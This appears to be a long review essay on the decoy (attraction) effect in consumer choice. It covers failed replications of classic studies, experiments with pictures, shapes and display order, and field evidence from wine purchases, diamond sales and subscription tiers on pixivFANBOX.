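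A weakness of the television and juice studies is that replacing a rating with a picture or a phrase may also change how good people think the option is. When people translated the juice descriptions into scores, the averages were close to the original ratings, but only 10% of individuals gave three scores that were each within 10 points of those ratings. The format also changed how popular the $350 television was when no decoy was present. Compared with ratings, images made it more popular in the first study and slightly less popular in the large rerun. The wheels are the cleanest comparison because people read them accurately.

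The last six studies used a choice with consequences inside the experiment. People picked a server from which to download photographs, trading image quality against waiting time. They read about each attribute, experienced it, or did both. None of the six studies produced a significant effect. The largest gain, from 33% to 45%, came from the version with no numbers, followed by the numeric version, from 43% to 51%. With around 100 people in each group, gains of this size can easily be noise, but non-significant results from small studies do not prove that the effect is zero.

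### The subscription and the pen

The best-known example of a decoy is a magazine subscription. Readers can buy web access alone or pay $125 for print and web together. The decoy is print alone, also for $125. In *Predictably Irrational* (2008), the psychologist Dan Ariely reports that adding the decoy raised the share of his business students who chose the combined subscription from 32% to 84%.

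Ran Kivetz, Oded Netzer and V. Srinivasan had used the same example in a 2004 paper and found a rise from 43% to 72%. Their two groups had 30 and 29 students, so the true gain could plausibly have been anywhere from about 5 to more than 50 percentage points.

Frederick, Lee and Baskin gave the original materials to 256 picnickers in Boston. The share who chose the combined subscription was 26% without the decoy and 23% with it. Among another 259 picnickers, who could also decline to subscribe, it was 14% without the decoy and 15% with it. In an online version with 2,003 people, it was 25% without the decoy and 21% with it.

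The online result is hard to interpret on its own because 18% of people chose the decoy, the print subscription. Some may have been clicking at random, and others may have seen no value in the website. But the decoy did not change how people chose between the other two offers. Among online participants who did not choose print, about 25% chose the combined subscription whether or not the decoy was present. Among the picnickers, that share changed by only about one percentage point.

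In their 1992 pen study, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky used real goods. They told 221 people that they might receive $6 and asked if they would swap it for a good pen. Some could also swap it for a worse pen, which only 2% wanted. The share who took the good pen rose from 36% to 46% when the worse pen was available, but the increase was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). When 518 picnickers made the same choice hypothetically, the good pen's share fell when the worse pen was added, from 33% to 30% in one wording and from 38% to 32% in another.

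Frederick and colleagues knew of five published studies that had found the effect with options more lifelike than a table of numbers. They tried to repeat all five and failed each time. Besides the subscription and pen studies, the five included a choice between paper towels and tissues, a task of judging which rectangle is largest, and a 1998 study by Sankar Sen that used short verbal descriptions of a restaurant's food and atmosphere.

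Sen's result shows how much the effect can depend on whether the analysis includes people who choose the decoy. In the published figures, the target's share rose from 38% to 61%, but 18 of the 46 people who saw the decoy chose it, and Sen excluded them from the analysis. With them included, the target's share was about 37%, almost the same as the 38% in the core set. In the replication, with 199 participants, 4% chose the decoy and the target's share went from 47% to 49%.

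The tissue half of the replication had a similar problem. About one in five of the students who handled the tissues preferred the intended decoy, so this half was a weak test of the effect. The paper-towel half did not have this problem, but the target's share of choices rose only from 24% to 27%, a difference far from statistically significant.

### More failures, and the replies

Yang and Lynn (2014), like Frederick, Lee and Baskin, mostly failed to produce the attraction effect. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* reports that 11 of 91 attempts succeeded, using 73 choice sets from 23 kinds of product. If decoys had no effect, about five of the 91 might still pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so the 11 probably include some real effects. But 11 is significantly fewer than the studies had the statistical power to find.

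Yang and Lynn also found that meaningful verbal descriptions and pictures each substantially reduced the size of the effect. With options presented in either way, attraction effects appeared no more often than expected by chance. This fits the juice study, where removing the number and leaving the words eliminated the effect. So whether people read about an option or see it doesn't fully explain when the effect occurs.

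Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who had run the 1982 experiments, replied the same year in defense of the effect, listing conditions that inhibit it. For example, people may fail to see that the target dominates the decoy, or they may regard the third option as a serious rival to the target. They conceded that strict asymmetric dominance is rare in markets, which considerably limits the effect's practical importance but preserves the theoretical point that regularity can fail.

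Simonson, who co-authored the pen and paper-towel studies, was less conciliatory in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*. He argued that other influences on a choice, such as the attributes themselves and what people value, usually matter more than a dominance relation, so it should surprise nobody when they outweigh it. He also thought that the replications had not copied the originals accurately enough, and that most of Yang and Lynn's studies did not properly test the effect.

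Each of these objections applies to some of the failures. The people who preferred the cheaper tissues clearly did not see them as a dominated option. In the drinks study, 13% chose the intended decoy, the supermarket's own orange juice, over milk and the branded juice, perhaps because it was 20 cents cheaper than the brand.

The wheel gambles are a problem for this explanation. Only one of the 324 people who saw a decoy on a wheel in the first two studies chose it. In the second study the target and decoy offered the same chance of winning, $33 in one case and $30 in the other, and it's hard to see how anyone could have missed which was better. (One could still argue that people avoided the decoy without consciously comparing it with the target. But then a low rate of decoy choices could not show that they had noticed dominance in the numeric studies either.)

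The objection about stronger influences is hardest to rule out for flavours and films. If half of a group loves cherry and the other half loves grape, the group splits evenly even though hardly anyone is undecided. But in the gambles, the prizes and odds stayed the same, and the decoy changed many people's choices when the odds appeared as percentages. Firm preferences can explain the weaker effect with wheels only if showing the odds as a wheel makes preferences firmer.

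Simonson's complaint about accuracy is strongest for the pen and the rectangles. In the original pen study, participants had a chance of receiving the option they chose, but the picnickers did not. In the rectangle replication, participants made 40 judgements instead of 720. The complaint is weaker for the subscription, because the picnickers saw the same offers in the same design. They were not business students, but a bias that supposedly affects people in general should appear in other groups too.

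He also claimed that the effect often appears when price is one of the attributes, both in properly designed studies and in reality. Price was an attribute of the hotel rooms, the drinks, the subscription and the televisions shown as images, but the effect did not appear with any of them. Leaving sales data aside, *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options* reports a large experiment on a flight-booking site that did not find the effect either.

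### Films matched to each viewer

If a decoy fails because people have firm tastes or do not agree that it is worse, an experimenter can first find out what each person likes and build the choices around that. Anna Trendl, Neil Stewart and Timothy Mullett did this with films in two preregistered experiments, which appear in Trendl's doctoral thesis, *Essays on context effects in behavioural economics* (2019).

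A decoy should resemble its target, but films can't be placed on two scales, so it isn't obvious what it means for a film to resemble *Rocky*. Trendl used latent semantic analysis, a statistical technique that finds themes in text from the words that tend to occur together. It gave each film a position on 20 themes, so she could calculate the distance between any two films.

Participants in the first experiment rated films. An algorithm then used the ratings and distances to select each person's options, so that a decoy was close to its target but that person liked it less. After choosing, participants rated how similar the films seemed, which provided a check on the distances. For the second experiment, Trendl had people's own similarity ratings for the candidate pairs.

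She found no attraction effect in either experiment and concluded that it does not extend to real-world choices, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one kind of product. But the design rules out two easy explanations for the null result, because each viewer had rated the decoy lower and the pairs had passed a similarity test. The studies with jelly beans and scarves could not be as sure that each participant saw the decoy as worse, since a decoy that most people dislike may still be somebody's favourite.

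People may also find it hard to judge a film's attributes separately. Psychologists call dimensions separable if people can attend to one and ignore the other, as with price and weight. They call them integral if the two blend into a single impression, as with the brightness and intensity of a colour. Trendl tested this idea with coloured patches and with a numeric version of the same choices. The results were mixed, possibly because of how she designed the experiment, and she drew no conclusion from them.

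### Bottles that work and logos that backfire

Experimenters have reported the attraction effect in animals, which cannot read a quality rating, even though the critics' results seemed to show that the effect needs numbers. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, suggested that people instead need an attribute they can perceive as a magnitude. This could be a number or the size of a bottle, since anyone can see that one bottle is about twice as big as another. Colour does not qualify, because people do not see green as a larger or smaller amount than red.

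They asked roughly 1,500 people in the United Kingdom to imagine buying olive oil. Participants saw no numbers. A photograph showed a big full bottle and a small full bottle, and participants knew that big bottles cost more. The decoy was the same size as one of the two, and so the same price, but held less oil.

The big decoy raised the big bottle's share from 42.5% to 69.9%, and the small decoy raised the small bottle's share from 57.5% to 80.1%. These gains are larger than most numeric studies report, and both violate regularity. Brendl and colleagues left out the 24 people who chose a decoy, but even if all 24 had been in the same group, the target's share there would still have risen by at least 18 points.

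The effect survived when they added price tags and when they changed the position of the decoy, even with the other full bottle standing between it and its target. (Layout can matter a great deal in other tasks.) It also appeared with three other kinds of picture, this time in comparisons between mirror-image decoys:

- On a seating plan for a debate, the share choosing the right-hand seat rose from 40% to 58% when the decoy moved from the left side to the right.
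- In a game where a ball had to stop on the white part of a pool table, the bigger table's share rose from 32% to 42%.
- For photographs printed on paper, which differed in size and resolution, the larger print's share rose from 28% to 57%.

Halving these differences gives average gains over the core set of about 9, 5 and 14 points.

When the options varied in colour, pattern or shape, however, Brendl and colleagues found that the target lost share every time a decoy was added to the core set.

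| Options | Flaw in the decoy | Target without decoy | Target with decoy | People in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf fabrics | A less attractive design | 64.8% | 55.2% | 768 |
| Business logos | Uneven spacing between letters | 55.0% | 46.0% | 1,947 |
| Arrow signs | A misshapen arrow | 40.3% | 31.5% | 2,434 |

The scarf result is the weakest of the three. After the main choice, participants chose between the target and the decoy alone, and Brendl and colleagues dropped the 677 who preferred the decoy or couldn't decide, nearly half of the sample. Seeing all three fabrics first may have influenced who was dropped. The logo and sign results don't have this problem. Only 1.5% of the people who saw the flawed logo chose it, and only 0.2% chose the misshapen arrow, so the 9 points the target lost must have gone mostly to the competitor.

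These results are the best evidence of repulsion effects in this literature, because the samples are large and almost nobody wanted the decoy. They also confirm a suspicion in *The Limits of Attraction* that had rested on much weaker evidence. Frederick and colleagues suggested that the decoy may taint the target, citing a thought experiment by the economist David Kreps in which the prospect of mediocre French food makes excellent French food less appealing. Brendl and colleagues offer a version of this explanation in which people put the two similar logos in one category and judge both by what is typical of that category.

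If tainting is the cause, a decoy should do more damage the closer it is to the target. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* sets out this prediction alongside a rival explanation based on extreme values, which doesn't require tainting. Suppose the target, competitor and decoy are all extremely fast laptops. The buyer may stop caring about speed and choose on battery life, which favours the competitor. The rival explanation can't easily account for the arrow signs, however, since shape and colour scheme have no extreme values in this sense.

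The bottles also help explain why decoys work. The small decoy holds less oil than anything else on the shelf, so it widens the range of quantities, the attribute on which the small bottle is weak, and range scaling predicts that it will help the small bottle. But the big bottle's weakness is its price, and the big decoy costs the same. The big decoy must also contain more oil than the small bottle, or the small bottle would dominate it too. It therefore extends neither range, like the laptop at (7, 4), and range scaling predicts no gain, but the actual gain was 27 points. Choosing by reasons explains both cases, because anyone can see that a full bottle is a better buy than a half-empty one at the same price.

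This explanation accounts reasonably well for most of the 19 studies with tasted or pictured options, since flavours, brands and film actors are not magnitudes. It also explains why Trendl found no attraction effect with films, but not why logos showed a reversed effect when films showed none.

Brendl and colleagues' account does not explain the wheel results. The shaded part of a wheel is a magnitude that people read to within a couple of points, but the decoy failed there and worked with pool tables, where the white part is also a magnitude. Pooling the four wheel comparisons gives a change of about −3 points, with a 95% interval from −8 to +2. That interval excludes the average gain of 5 points from the pool tables, so the two results are not just different estimates of the same small effect. The televisions pose the same problem. Frederick and colleagues varied the sharpness of an image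 and found no attraction effect, while Brendl and colleagues varied the resolution of a print and found a large one. Brendl and colleagues say that a visible magnitude is neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect, so these cases don't refute their account, but they remain unexplained.

The cases do differ in how they presented the two attributes. The wheels paired a shaded area with a written prize in dollars, and the televisions paired a picture with a written price. People could see both attributes in the pool tables and the prints, and could read both in the classic experiments. A decoy may work when the two attributes come in the same form and fail when people have to trade a picture against a number. Brendl and colleagues put price tags on the bottles because they had considered this possibility. But a buyer could already tell from a bottle's size which one cost more, so the tags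 added little to the picture. A fairer test would use the wheels again and show the prize as a pile of coins.

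## How layout, order and time pressure weaken or reverse the effect

Most explanations of the attraction effect assume that people compare the decoy with the target. Layout influences which options people compare, so it could also change the decoy's effect. Much of the research on layout uses simple shapes instead of products.

### Judging rectangles

In the rectangle task, participants see three rectangles and pick the one with the largest area. Height and width take the place of attributes like speed and battery life. In the version Evans, Holmes and colleagues used for *The Impact of Presentation Order on Attraction and Repulsion Effects in Decision-making*, a typical target is 80 pixels wide and 50 high, and the competitor is 50 wide and 80 high, so their areas are equal. The decoy is about as wide as the target but only about 42 pixels high.

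People have no brand preferences among rectangles, and there is a right answer. On some trials one rectangle is the largest, so researchers can check whether participants are paying attention. Each choice takes only a few seconds, so one person can make hundreds of them (720 in this case). This lets researchers detect shifts of one or two percentage points, which would be indistinguishable from noise if each person chose a single television.

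Researchers usually report the target's relative share, its share of the choices that went to the target or the competitor. Each shape is the target equally often, so a decoy with no influence gives 50%. A relative share of 55% corresponds to a 10-point gap in the mirror-image comparison. Researchers call a relative share reliably below 50% a repulsion effect.

### Options in a triangle

Early studies put the rectangles in a row and found an attraction effect. In *When the Good Looks Bad*, Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling (2018) ran four preregistered experiments with shapes to test whether a decoy could make the target beside it less appealing. When the shapes were arranged in a triangle, the effect reversed. The researchers concluded that both the display and the design of the shapes influenced people's choices.

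Arranging options in a triangle doesn't always reverse the effect. In 2014, Noguchi and Stewart arranged consumer goods this way and found strong attraction effects, with relative shares of 80% for highlighters and 82% for paper towels.

Spektor, Kellen and Klauer (2022), in *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice*, tested whether the reversal was limited to judgements of size. Each option was a pair of partly filled bars, and the three options were arranged in a triangle. In one session, participants picked the option whose bars were fullest overall. In another, at least a week apart, the same bars represented gambles with an equal chance of paying either of two amounts, up to €2 each. The 55 people in the analysis made 700 choices per session while a camera tracked their eyes.

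Spektor and colleagues expected repulsion with the shapes and attraction with the gambles, but found repulsion with both. The target's relative share was 48.1% for shapes (95% interval 47.4 to 48.7) and 48.7% for gambles (47.5 to 49.8). The standardised effect sizes, 0.77 and 0.32, make these shifts of one or two points from 50% seem much bigger because people differed little from one another. The repulsion was strongest when the decoy was only slightly worse than the target and almost vanished when the decoy was clearly worse.

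Confusing the decoy with the target could alone account for the whole reversal in these figures. If the decoy takes 4% of choices, all from the target, the target's share relative to the competitor falls from 50% to 48%, even though the competitor gains nothing. In the shape task, the option with the lowest value, usually the decoy, received 9% of choices.

Spektor and colleagues considered this and replied that the target's relative share was still about 49% on the 124 easiest trials, where people chose the decoy only 2.4% of the time. But if all of those choices came from the target, its relative share would fall from 50% to 48.8%, so the competitor need not have gained anything on these trials either. They calculated that this explanation would require people to treat the target and decoy as equivalent on 8% to 10% of these trials, which they found implausible. It may be plausible, since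 people still failed to pick the best option on 13% of them. The experiment shows that the decoy did not help the target, but it is weak evidence that the decoy made the target look worse.

The eye movements may explain why the decoy did not help. Participants looked back and forth between one option's two bars more often than they compared the same bar across options (58% of these eye movements stayed within an option with the shapes, and 55% with the gambles). They were more likely to choose the target on trials where they made more comparisons across options. In Noguchi and Stewart's study, which found an attraction effect, comparisons across options were more common than those within an option. However, the analysis counted comparisons between all pairs of options together, so it cannot show that comparing the target with the decoy made the difference.

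### Tables, graphs and the order of the list

Consumer choices give a more reassuring picture. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, recruited 2,293 people online and asked each of them to make 12 choices among highlighters, paper towels, walking shoes, apartments, laptops and cars. About 2,000 of them chose from sets that included a decoy. The experiment varied how the options appeared:

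- as numbers in a table or as bar graphs
- with each option in its own row, which is meant to help people compare one attribute at a time, or in its own column, which is meant to make them consider each option as a whole
- in each of the six possible orders of target, competitor and decoy.

These choices produced 24 kinds of display. The target's relative share was above 50% in all of them, and significantly above 50% in 23 after correcting for the number of tests. In the other display, a bar graph with options in columns and the competitor between the target and decoy, the share was 54.4%.

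Hasan and colleagues took three predictions from earlier papers and described their tests as exploratory, although the journal had accepted the design before they collected the data. As predicted, the effect was stronger with numbers than with graphs (62.3% against 58.2%) and weaker when the competitor was between the target and the decoy. The third prediction, about rows and columns, failed, with relative shares of 60.3% and 60.2%. It came from a 2019 study by Andrea Cataldo and Andrew Cohen, in which the attraction effect disappeared when the display encouraged people to consider each option as a whole.

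Judging by the number of choices in the main analysis, about 6% went to the decoy. The target's share of all choices was therefore about 57%, so the two options' shares add up to about 113%, which violates regularity. The effect occurred with bar graphs, as it did with the olive oil bottles, so it does not need printed numbers. But each graph showed two separate, labelled attributes, so the study provides little evidence about jelly beans or photographs of hotel rooms.

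Evans and colleagues studied order more directly by showing rectangles one at a time, for one second each. In a second experiment, they used a decoy that was equally inferior in size to both other rectangles, so it favoured neither. They also reanalysed a 2015 experiment in which all three rectangles appeared in a row. The table compares the target's relative share in these experiments with its share in the consumer choices.

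| Order | Consumer goods | Rectangles in a row | Rectangles one at a time | One at a time, neutral decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, target, competitor | 66.1% | 65.7% | 56.0% | 49.1% |
| Competitor, target, decoy | 61.2% | 58.6% | 58.7% | 59.2% |
| Competitor, decoy, target | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.2% | 63.6% |
| Target, decoy, competitor | 60.9% | 62.1% | 40.3% | 39.0% |
| Decoy, competitor, target | 57.2% | 36.5% | 47.5% | 51.5% |
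| Target, competitor, decoy | 56.1% | 43.3% | 40.8% | 41.3% |

(With the neutral decoy, "target" and "competitor" are only labels carried over from the first experiment.)

When the rectangles appeared one at a time, the target did badly if it came first and well if the competitor came first. The same happened with the neutral decoy, so these reversals can't be due to the target's dominance over the decoy. Evans and colleagues suggest that people partly forget the first rectangle by the time they choose. Averaging each order with the one that swaps the target and competitor cancels the advantage of coming later. The target's share is then between 49.7% and 51.7%, so the decoy itself had very little effect.

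Evans et al. and Hasan et al. both argue that when options are shown together, people compare neighbouring ones more easily, so they choose the target more often when it is next to the decoy and less often when the competitor is between them. This is plausible, but people may also prefer whichever option is in the middle. When the decoy is at one end of a row of three, the option next to it is always the middle one.

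The orders with the decoy in the middle help separate these explanations. If only proximity to the decoy mattered, the target should do equally well whether it or the decoy is in the middle, because the two are adjacent either way. For the consumer goods, the average relative share was 63.7% with the target in the middle, 60.5% with the decoy there and 56.7% with the competitor there. A mild preference for the middle would produce these nearly equal steps. For the row of rectangles, the figures were 62%, 57% and 40%. The much larger second drop suggests that separating the target from the decoy considerably reduced the target's share in that task.

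People also differ in how readily they group things that are close together. *Attraction to similar options* (Izakson, Zeevi and Levy, 2020) found that participants who were better at seeing a row of dots as separate clusters also showed a stronger attraction effect when choosing gambles. This fits the idea that people treat the target and decoy as a pair, but the study did not test whether moving the two closer together on a screen changes the effect.

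### Less time to compare

Accumulation models imply that hurrying people should weaken the attraction effect. Rath and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Pettibone as evidence that time limits can reduce the effect by giving people less chance to compare options.

Time pressure does not convincingly explain the reversal in the eye-tracking study, though. Participants had five seconds per choice but took a little over two on average, and they ran out of time in only about 1% of trials. People may hurry even without a deadline, particularly when they have 700 choices to get through.

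### Decoys that lose to both options

Rath and colleagues offer a different explanation for the failures with shapes. The 80-by-42-pixel decoy is smaller than both the target and the competitor. Someone who judges area correctly will choose either one over it, so it does not meet the pairwise definition of asymmetric dominance that Rath and colleagues use.

They designed new shapes that came closer to meeting it. Each was a rectangle with a triangular notch cut into every side, which made it look like a star. Participants imagined that the shapes were drawn in sand and chose the one that needed the least extra sand to become a square. The two attributes were the width of the rectangle and the depth of the notches.

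In the first experiment, 61 students compared the decoy with either the target or the competitor. With stars, they were 18 percentage points more accurate when comparing it with the target. With rectangles, the gap was 8.5 points. The target's advantage over the decoy was therefore easier to see than the competitor's, especially with stars.

The second experiment showed 42 students three stars in a triangle. The target's relative share was 53.7%, which Rath and colleagues believe is the first attraction effect found with shapes in that arrangement. The third experiment showed 68 students rectangles in a triangle. The target's relative share was 50.0%, and a Bayesian test favoured no effect by about seven to one. The experiment did not replicate the reversal from *When the Good Looks Bad*, but neither it nor the second experiment was preregistered.

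The fourth experiment tested why a triangular layout might matter. Forty-two students compared pairs of rectangles placed either side by side or diagonally, and rated the difficulty of each choice from 1 to 7. They found the target easier than the competitor to compare with the decoy, by 0.7 points when the shapes were side by side and 0.4 when they were diagonal. A triangle contains more diagonal pairs than a row does, so it could reduce the target's advantage. But this evidence comes from difficulty ratings, and participants were about equally accurate for the two kinds of pair (87% and 85%), so the accuracy gap from the first experiment had largely disappeared.

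The star task was harder overall, which could also explain its result. The informational account of Howes and colleagues predicts a stronger attraction effect when people are worse at calculating value. An experiment could separate the two explanations by making the rectangles harder to judge without changing which pairs were easy to compare.

Rath and colleagues extend their argument to Trendl's films. Viewers had rated each decoy at least three points lower than both the target and the competitor on a seven-point scale, so the decoy lost to both. This is a good objection, and the problem would be hard to fix. If a viewer judges films only by overall liking and likes the target and competitor equally, any film clearly worse than one is clearly worse than the other. A decoy can beat or match the competitor only if people weigh separate attributes against each other. That may be why decoys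 so often fail with things people judge as a whole.

### Which reversals this explains

The account predicts that a decoy which loses to both options will have no effect, so it doesn't explain why such a decoy would hurt the target. The reversals either have a different explanation or may not be real.

Rath and colleagues doubt the eye-tracking result. They reanalysed its data trial by trial, controlling for the other design features that varied, and found no significant effect in either direction. They argue that the original analysis mixed these features together, but this criticism is weak because the experiment combined them evenly, so averaging over them should not create a reversal. A simpler explanation for such a small shift is that people occasionally mistook the decoy for the target.

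The result for rectangles shown one at a time can also be explained, because the order mattered just as much with a neutral decoy. Neither explanation accounts for the results with the logos and arrow signs that Brendl and colleagues tested, where hardly anyone chose the decoy but the target still lost share to the competitor. Decoys that lose to both options can explain many null results, but not these reversals. Rath and colleagues accept that other studies have found genuine repulsion effects, and suggest that shifts in attention between pairs of options could produce them.

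### Arranging a list or table

The target's relative share was highest when the decoy came first, the target second and the competitor last, both for the consumer goods and for the row of rectangles. On average, the attraction effect was stronger with numbers than with bar graphs, but Hasan and colleagues found this difference only for highlighters and paper towels, not for apartments, laptops and cars. Swapping rows and columns made no overall difference.

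The effect may also be stronger when the two attributes have different units. If both are ratings out of ten, a reader can add them up and see that the decoy is worse than everything else. The apartments, laptops and cars all had ratings on such scales, and the target's relative share averaged about 58%, compared with about 64% for the highlighters and paper towels. But the scales may not be the cause, because Hasan and colleagues picked the highlighters and paper towels for their strong effects in Noguchi and Stewart's study. Even for those two products, the relative share was far below the 80% or so in the original.

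With consumer goods, going from the worst order to the best raised the target's relative share from 56% to 66%, so order changed the size of the effect but not its direction. The direction may not be the same for every table of numbers. In 2023, Yanjun Liu and Jennifer Trueblood asked people to choose between tasks described by their difficulty and length, and found a weak repulsion effect in every format they tried.

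Order can also influence choices when the decoy favours neither option. When Evans and colleagues showed rectangles one at a time with the neutral decoy last, people chose the second rectangle over the first by about 59% to 41%.

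## What decoys do to real purchases

Most people in the experiments described so far did not pay for what they chose. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed experiments on the attraction effect and 14 related effects in 30 marketing journals from 1982 to September 2025. Of 169 tests of the attraction effect, only ten (6%) required at least some participants to pay for the product they chose, and four (2%) took place in a real shop or a similar setting. Participants were free to buy nothing in 25 tests (15%).

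Experiments have become more realistic since 2015. Across all 15 effects, the share of tests with real payment rose from 3% to 12%, and the share that let people buy nothing rose from 17% to 44%. Field studies are still rare, though they rose from 1% to 3% of tests.

Lang rates the practical relevance of the attraction effect as high, but the rating requires only one realistic test to have found the effect, regardless of how many failed to. The review also covers only marketing journals, so it omits the flight-booking experiment that found no effect. Lang notes that the review is not a meta-analysis and does not estimate the size of the effect. The rating therefore means that decoys can work on paying customers, not that they usually do.

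It's also unclear whether realistic conditions strengthen or weaken the effect. Lang cites a 2017 study in which it was stronger when participants had to pay, even though people might think harder when spending their own money. The evidence on letting people buy nothing is mixed. A 2003 study found that this option strengthened the effect, while a 2016 study found a significant effect only when people had to choose something. So there is no standard reduction to apply to results from imaginary purchases when estimating the effect on real ones.

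In 1999, John Doyle and three colleagues tested the effect on supermarket sales of baked beans and found it there too. Of the 129 articles in Lang's review, theirs is one of only 13 that included real payment, the freedom not to buy and products suited to the participants. According to the website Business Psychology, Doyle doubted that decoys would last in a real market, since nobody makes a product just to help another sell. Huber, Payne and Puto likewise conceded that strict dominance is rare in markets. Doyle suggested that a company could create a decoy by leaving its old model on the shelf next to the improved one.

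### Wine in supermarkets

Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the attraction effect in loyalty-card records from a large British grocery chain. They analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by 755,158 customers between August and October 2019. Nobody added a decoy to the shelves, so they had to infer from the records which wines each shopper could have bought and which might have acted as decoys.

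They assumed that a shopper's options were all the wines people bought in the same store on the same day. They left out wines with fewer than 1,000 purchases overall and kept only option sets of five to 20 wines. For quality, they used each wine's average rating on Vivino, an app where people give wines one to five stars. The typical wine had about 450 ratings.

Devine and colleagues then picked 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had a higher rating. They excluded pairs in which one wine made up more than 75% of the pair's purchases. The two wines in each pair served as the target and the competitor. For each option set, they averaged the prices and ratings of all the other wines and checked whether either wine in the pair dominated this average.

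When neither wine dominated the average, shoppers chose the two almost equally often. The cheaper wine's share rose to about 52% when it dominated the average, and the more expensive wine's share rose to about 51% when it did. These percentages are calculated from the published regression coefficients, 0.08 and −0.04, using the approximation that a small coefficient shifts an even split by a quarter of its value.

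Devine and colleagues describe the effect as roughly a 1% change in preference. Out of every 100 purchases of either wine in the pair, one or two more went to the wine that dominated the average. This is a change in share within the pair, which doesn't mean the wine's sales rose by 1%. The analysis also ignores everyone who bought something else, so it can't show a violation of regularity. The comparable share in Hasan and colleagues' online experiment was about 60%, so the shift there was five to ten times as large.

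The "decoy" in this study is an average of the other wines, not a wine that shoppers could have seen on the shelf. Suppose the other wines are a £5 bottle with 3.5 stars and a £13 bottle with 4.1 stars, which average £9 and 3.8 stars. An £8 target with 3.9 stars dominates the average but neither bottle, because the first is cheaper and the second has a better rating. Devine and colleagues partly addressed this by also counting the individual wines that each target dominated. Going from dominating none of the other wines to dominating all of them raised the cheaper target's share by about 3 points and the more expensive target's by less than 1.

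The method also leaves out the best decoys, because a wine that nobody buys never appears in the records. Every wine in the analysis had at least 1,000 buyers. Devine and colleagues acknowledge this and add that shops would not stock a wine with no buyers for long.

### Other explanations for the wine result

Shoppers' tastes could produce the same pattern without any decoy. The expensive wine dominates the average only if the other wines cost even more, which is most likely in stores where people spend a lot on wine and may prefer the expensive one whatever else is on the shelf. The cheaper wine dominates the average only if the others have even lower ratings, which is most likely where shoppers care little about ratings and may prefer the cheaper one anyway. This is a serious concern because the comparison relies on stores with different assortments, as an earlier abstract by Devine, Goulding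 and colleagues, *Decoy Effects in a Massive Real-World Shopping Dataset*, explains.

The regression controls for the average price and rating in each option set, the lowest price, the highest rating, the number of wines and whether it was a weekend. These controls should account for some of the difference in tastes between stores. But the published formula has no term for the store or for the pair of wines. A cheap wine with an unusually good rating will dominate the average more often, and it will also outsell its more expensive partner more often because it is good value. A stronger test would follow the same pair in the same store as the other wines on offer changed.

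The published intervals probably also understate the statistical uncertainty. They are extremely narrow because there are so many purchases, but these come from only 24,803 option sets and 20 pairs of wines. Purchases made in the same store on the same day are not independent observations.

The effect seemed to depend on experience. Devine and colleagues divided shoppers by how often they appeared in the option sets, and found that frequent wine buyers were close to indifferent between the two wines whichever one dominated the average, while infrequent buyers showed a clear effect. Experienced buyers may have settled habits that a decoy can't easily disturb. Or they may know which wines they like, so Vivino ratings are a poor measure of quality for them and the supposed decoys aren't really worse.

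The size of this difference is unclear. The two published coefficients for it are 0.09, which is consistent with the other results, and −1.09. A coefficient of −1.09 would mean that infrequent buyers chose the cheaper wine about 75% of the time when it dominated the average. That is hard to reconcile with an overall figure of 52% unless infrequent buyers made very few of the purchases.

### Diamonds with better neighbours

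Diamonds are a better place to look for natural decoys because each stone is different and sellers list its attributes. The business school UBC Sauder gives the example of a 1.05-carat diamond that dominates a 1-carat one. Buyers can compare thousands of stones from many sellers, prices change constantly, and the better stone sometimes costs less, so a dominated diamond can appear without anyone planning it.

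Wu and Cosguner (2020), in *Profiting from the Decoy Effect*, analysed sales at a leading online jeweller. They estimated that shoppers had only an 11% to 25% chance of noticing that one stone dominated another. When shoppers did notice, the dominant stone's sale hazard (the rate at which unsold stones sell) rose to between 1.8 and 3.2 times its usual level. They estimated that the effect increased the retailer's gross profit by 14.3%.

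Wu and Cosguner used a model of market-level sales to infer both the chance that a buyer detects a decoy diamond and how much detection raises the dominant stone's sale rate, so an error in one estimate could affect the other. They did not ask buyers what they noticed or track their eyes. If the detection figure is treated as the proportion of buyers who notice a decoy, the average boost to a dominant stone's sale rate would be between 9% (if 11% notice and detection multiplies the rate by 1.8) and 55% (if 25% notice and it multiplies the rate by 3.2).

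Both numbers are consistent with the laboratory results, because dominance is much harder to notice in a catalogue of thousands than in a list of three. The average effect across all buyers will therefore be small even if the decoy strongly affects the few who notice it. The same could be true of the wine, especially since shoppers may never have seen the Vivino ratings.

But a diamond that dominates another is often a bargain compared with the rest of the market, so it would sell quickly even without the worse stone on the site. The profit estimate depends on how well the model separates the effect of a low price from the effect of a worse stone nearby. Faster sales also don't necessarily mean a larger choice share, since the buyer might otherwise have chosen another stone, gone to another shop or waited.

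### Subscription tiers for fans

An experiment can avoid these problems by randomizing who gets a decoy. Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino tried this on pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site where fans pay artists and other creators a monthly subscription (*Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, Kobe University discussion paper, 2024). In their example, a creator offers one plan for 300 yen a month and another with a different reward for 500 yen. The decoy costs 1,000 yen and offers the same reward as the 500-yen plan.

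Kato and colleagues started with an observational study comparing creators who added a decoy in June or July 2021 with creators who kept two plans. They measured how much each group's sales changed between May and August. Sales grew more among those who added a decoy, by 0.634 in natural logarithms. This means that sales were about 89% higher, although the paper describes the difference as 0.6%.

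Creators may add a plan when they are already becoming more popular or working harder to attract fans. The third plan also brings in money directly if anyone buys it, which is quite likely on a site where people pay to support artists they admire. For some fans, the 1,000-yen plan may not be a decoy, because part of what they want is to give the artist more money.

A second analysis examined which of the two original plans 10,000 new customers picked. Before any decoy appeared, the two groups of creators had similar results. Afterwards, the odds of choosing the 500-yen plan over the 300-yen plan were 1.71 times as high where there was a decoy. But that figure is for fans who had bought from no creators within the month. It falls to 1.17 for those who had bought from one and 0.80 for those who had bought from two, so the estimated effect disappears among people who buy from several.

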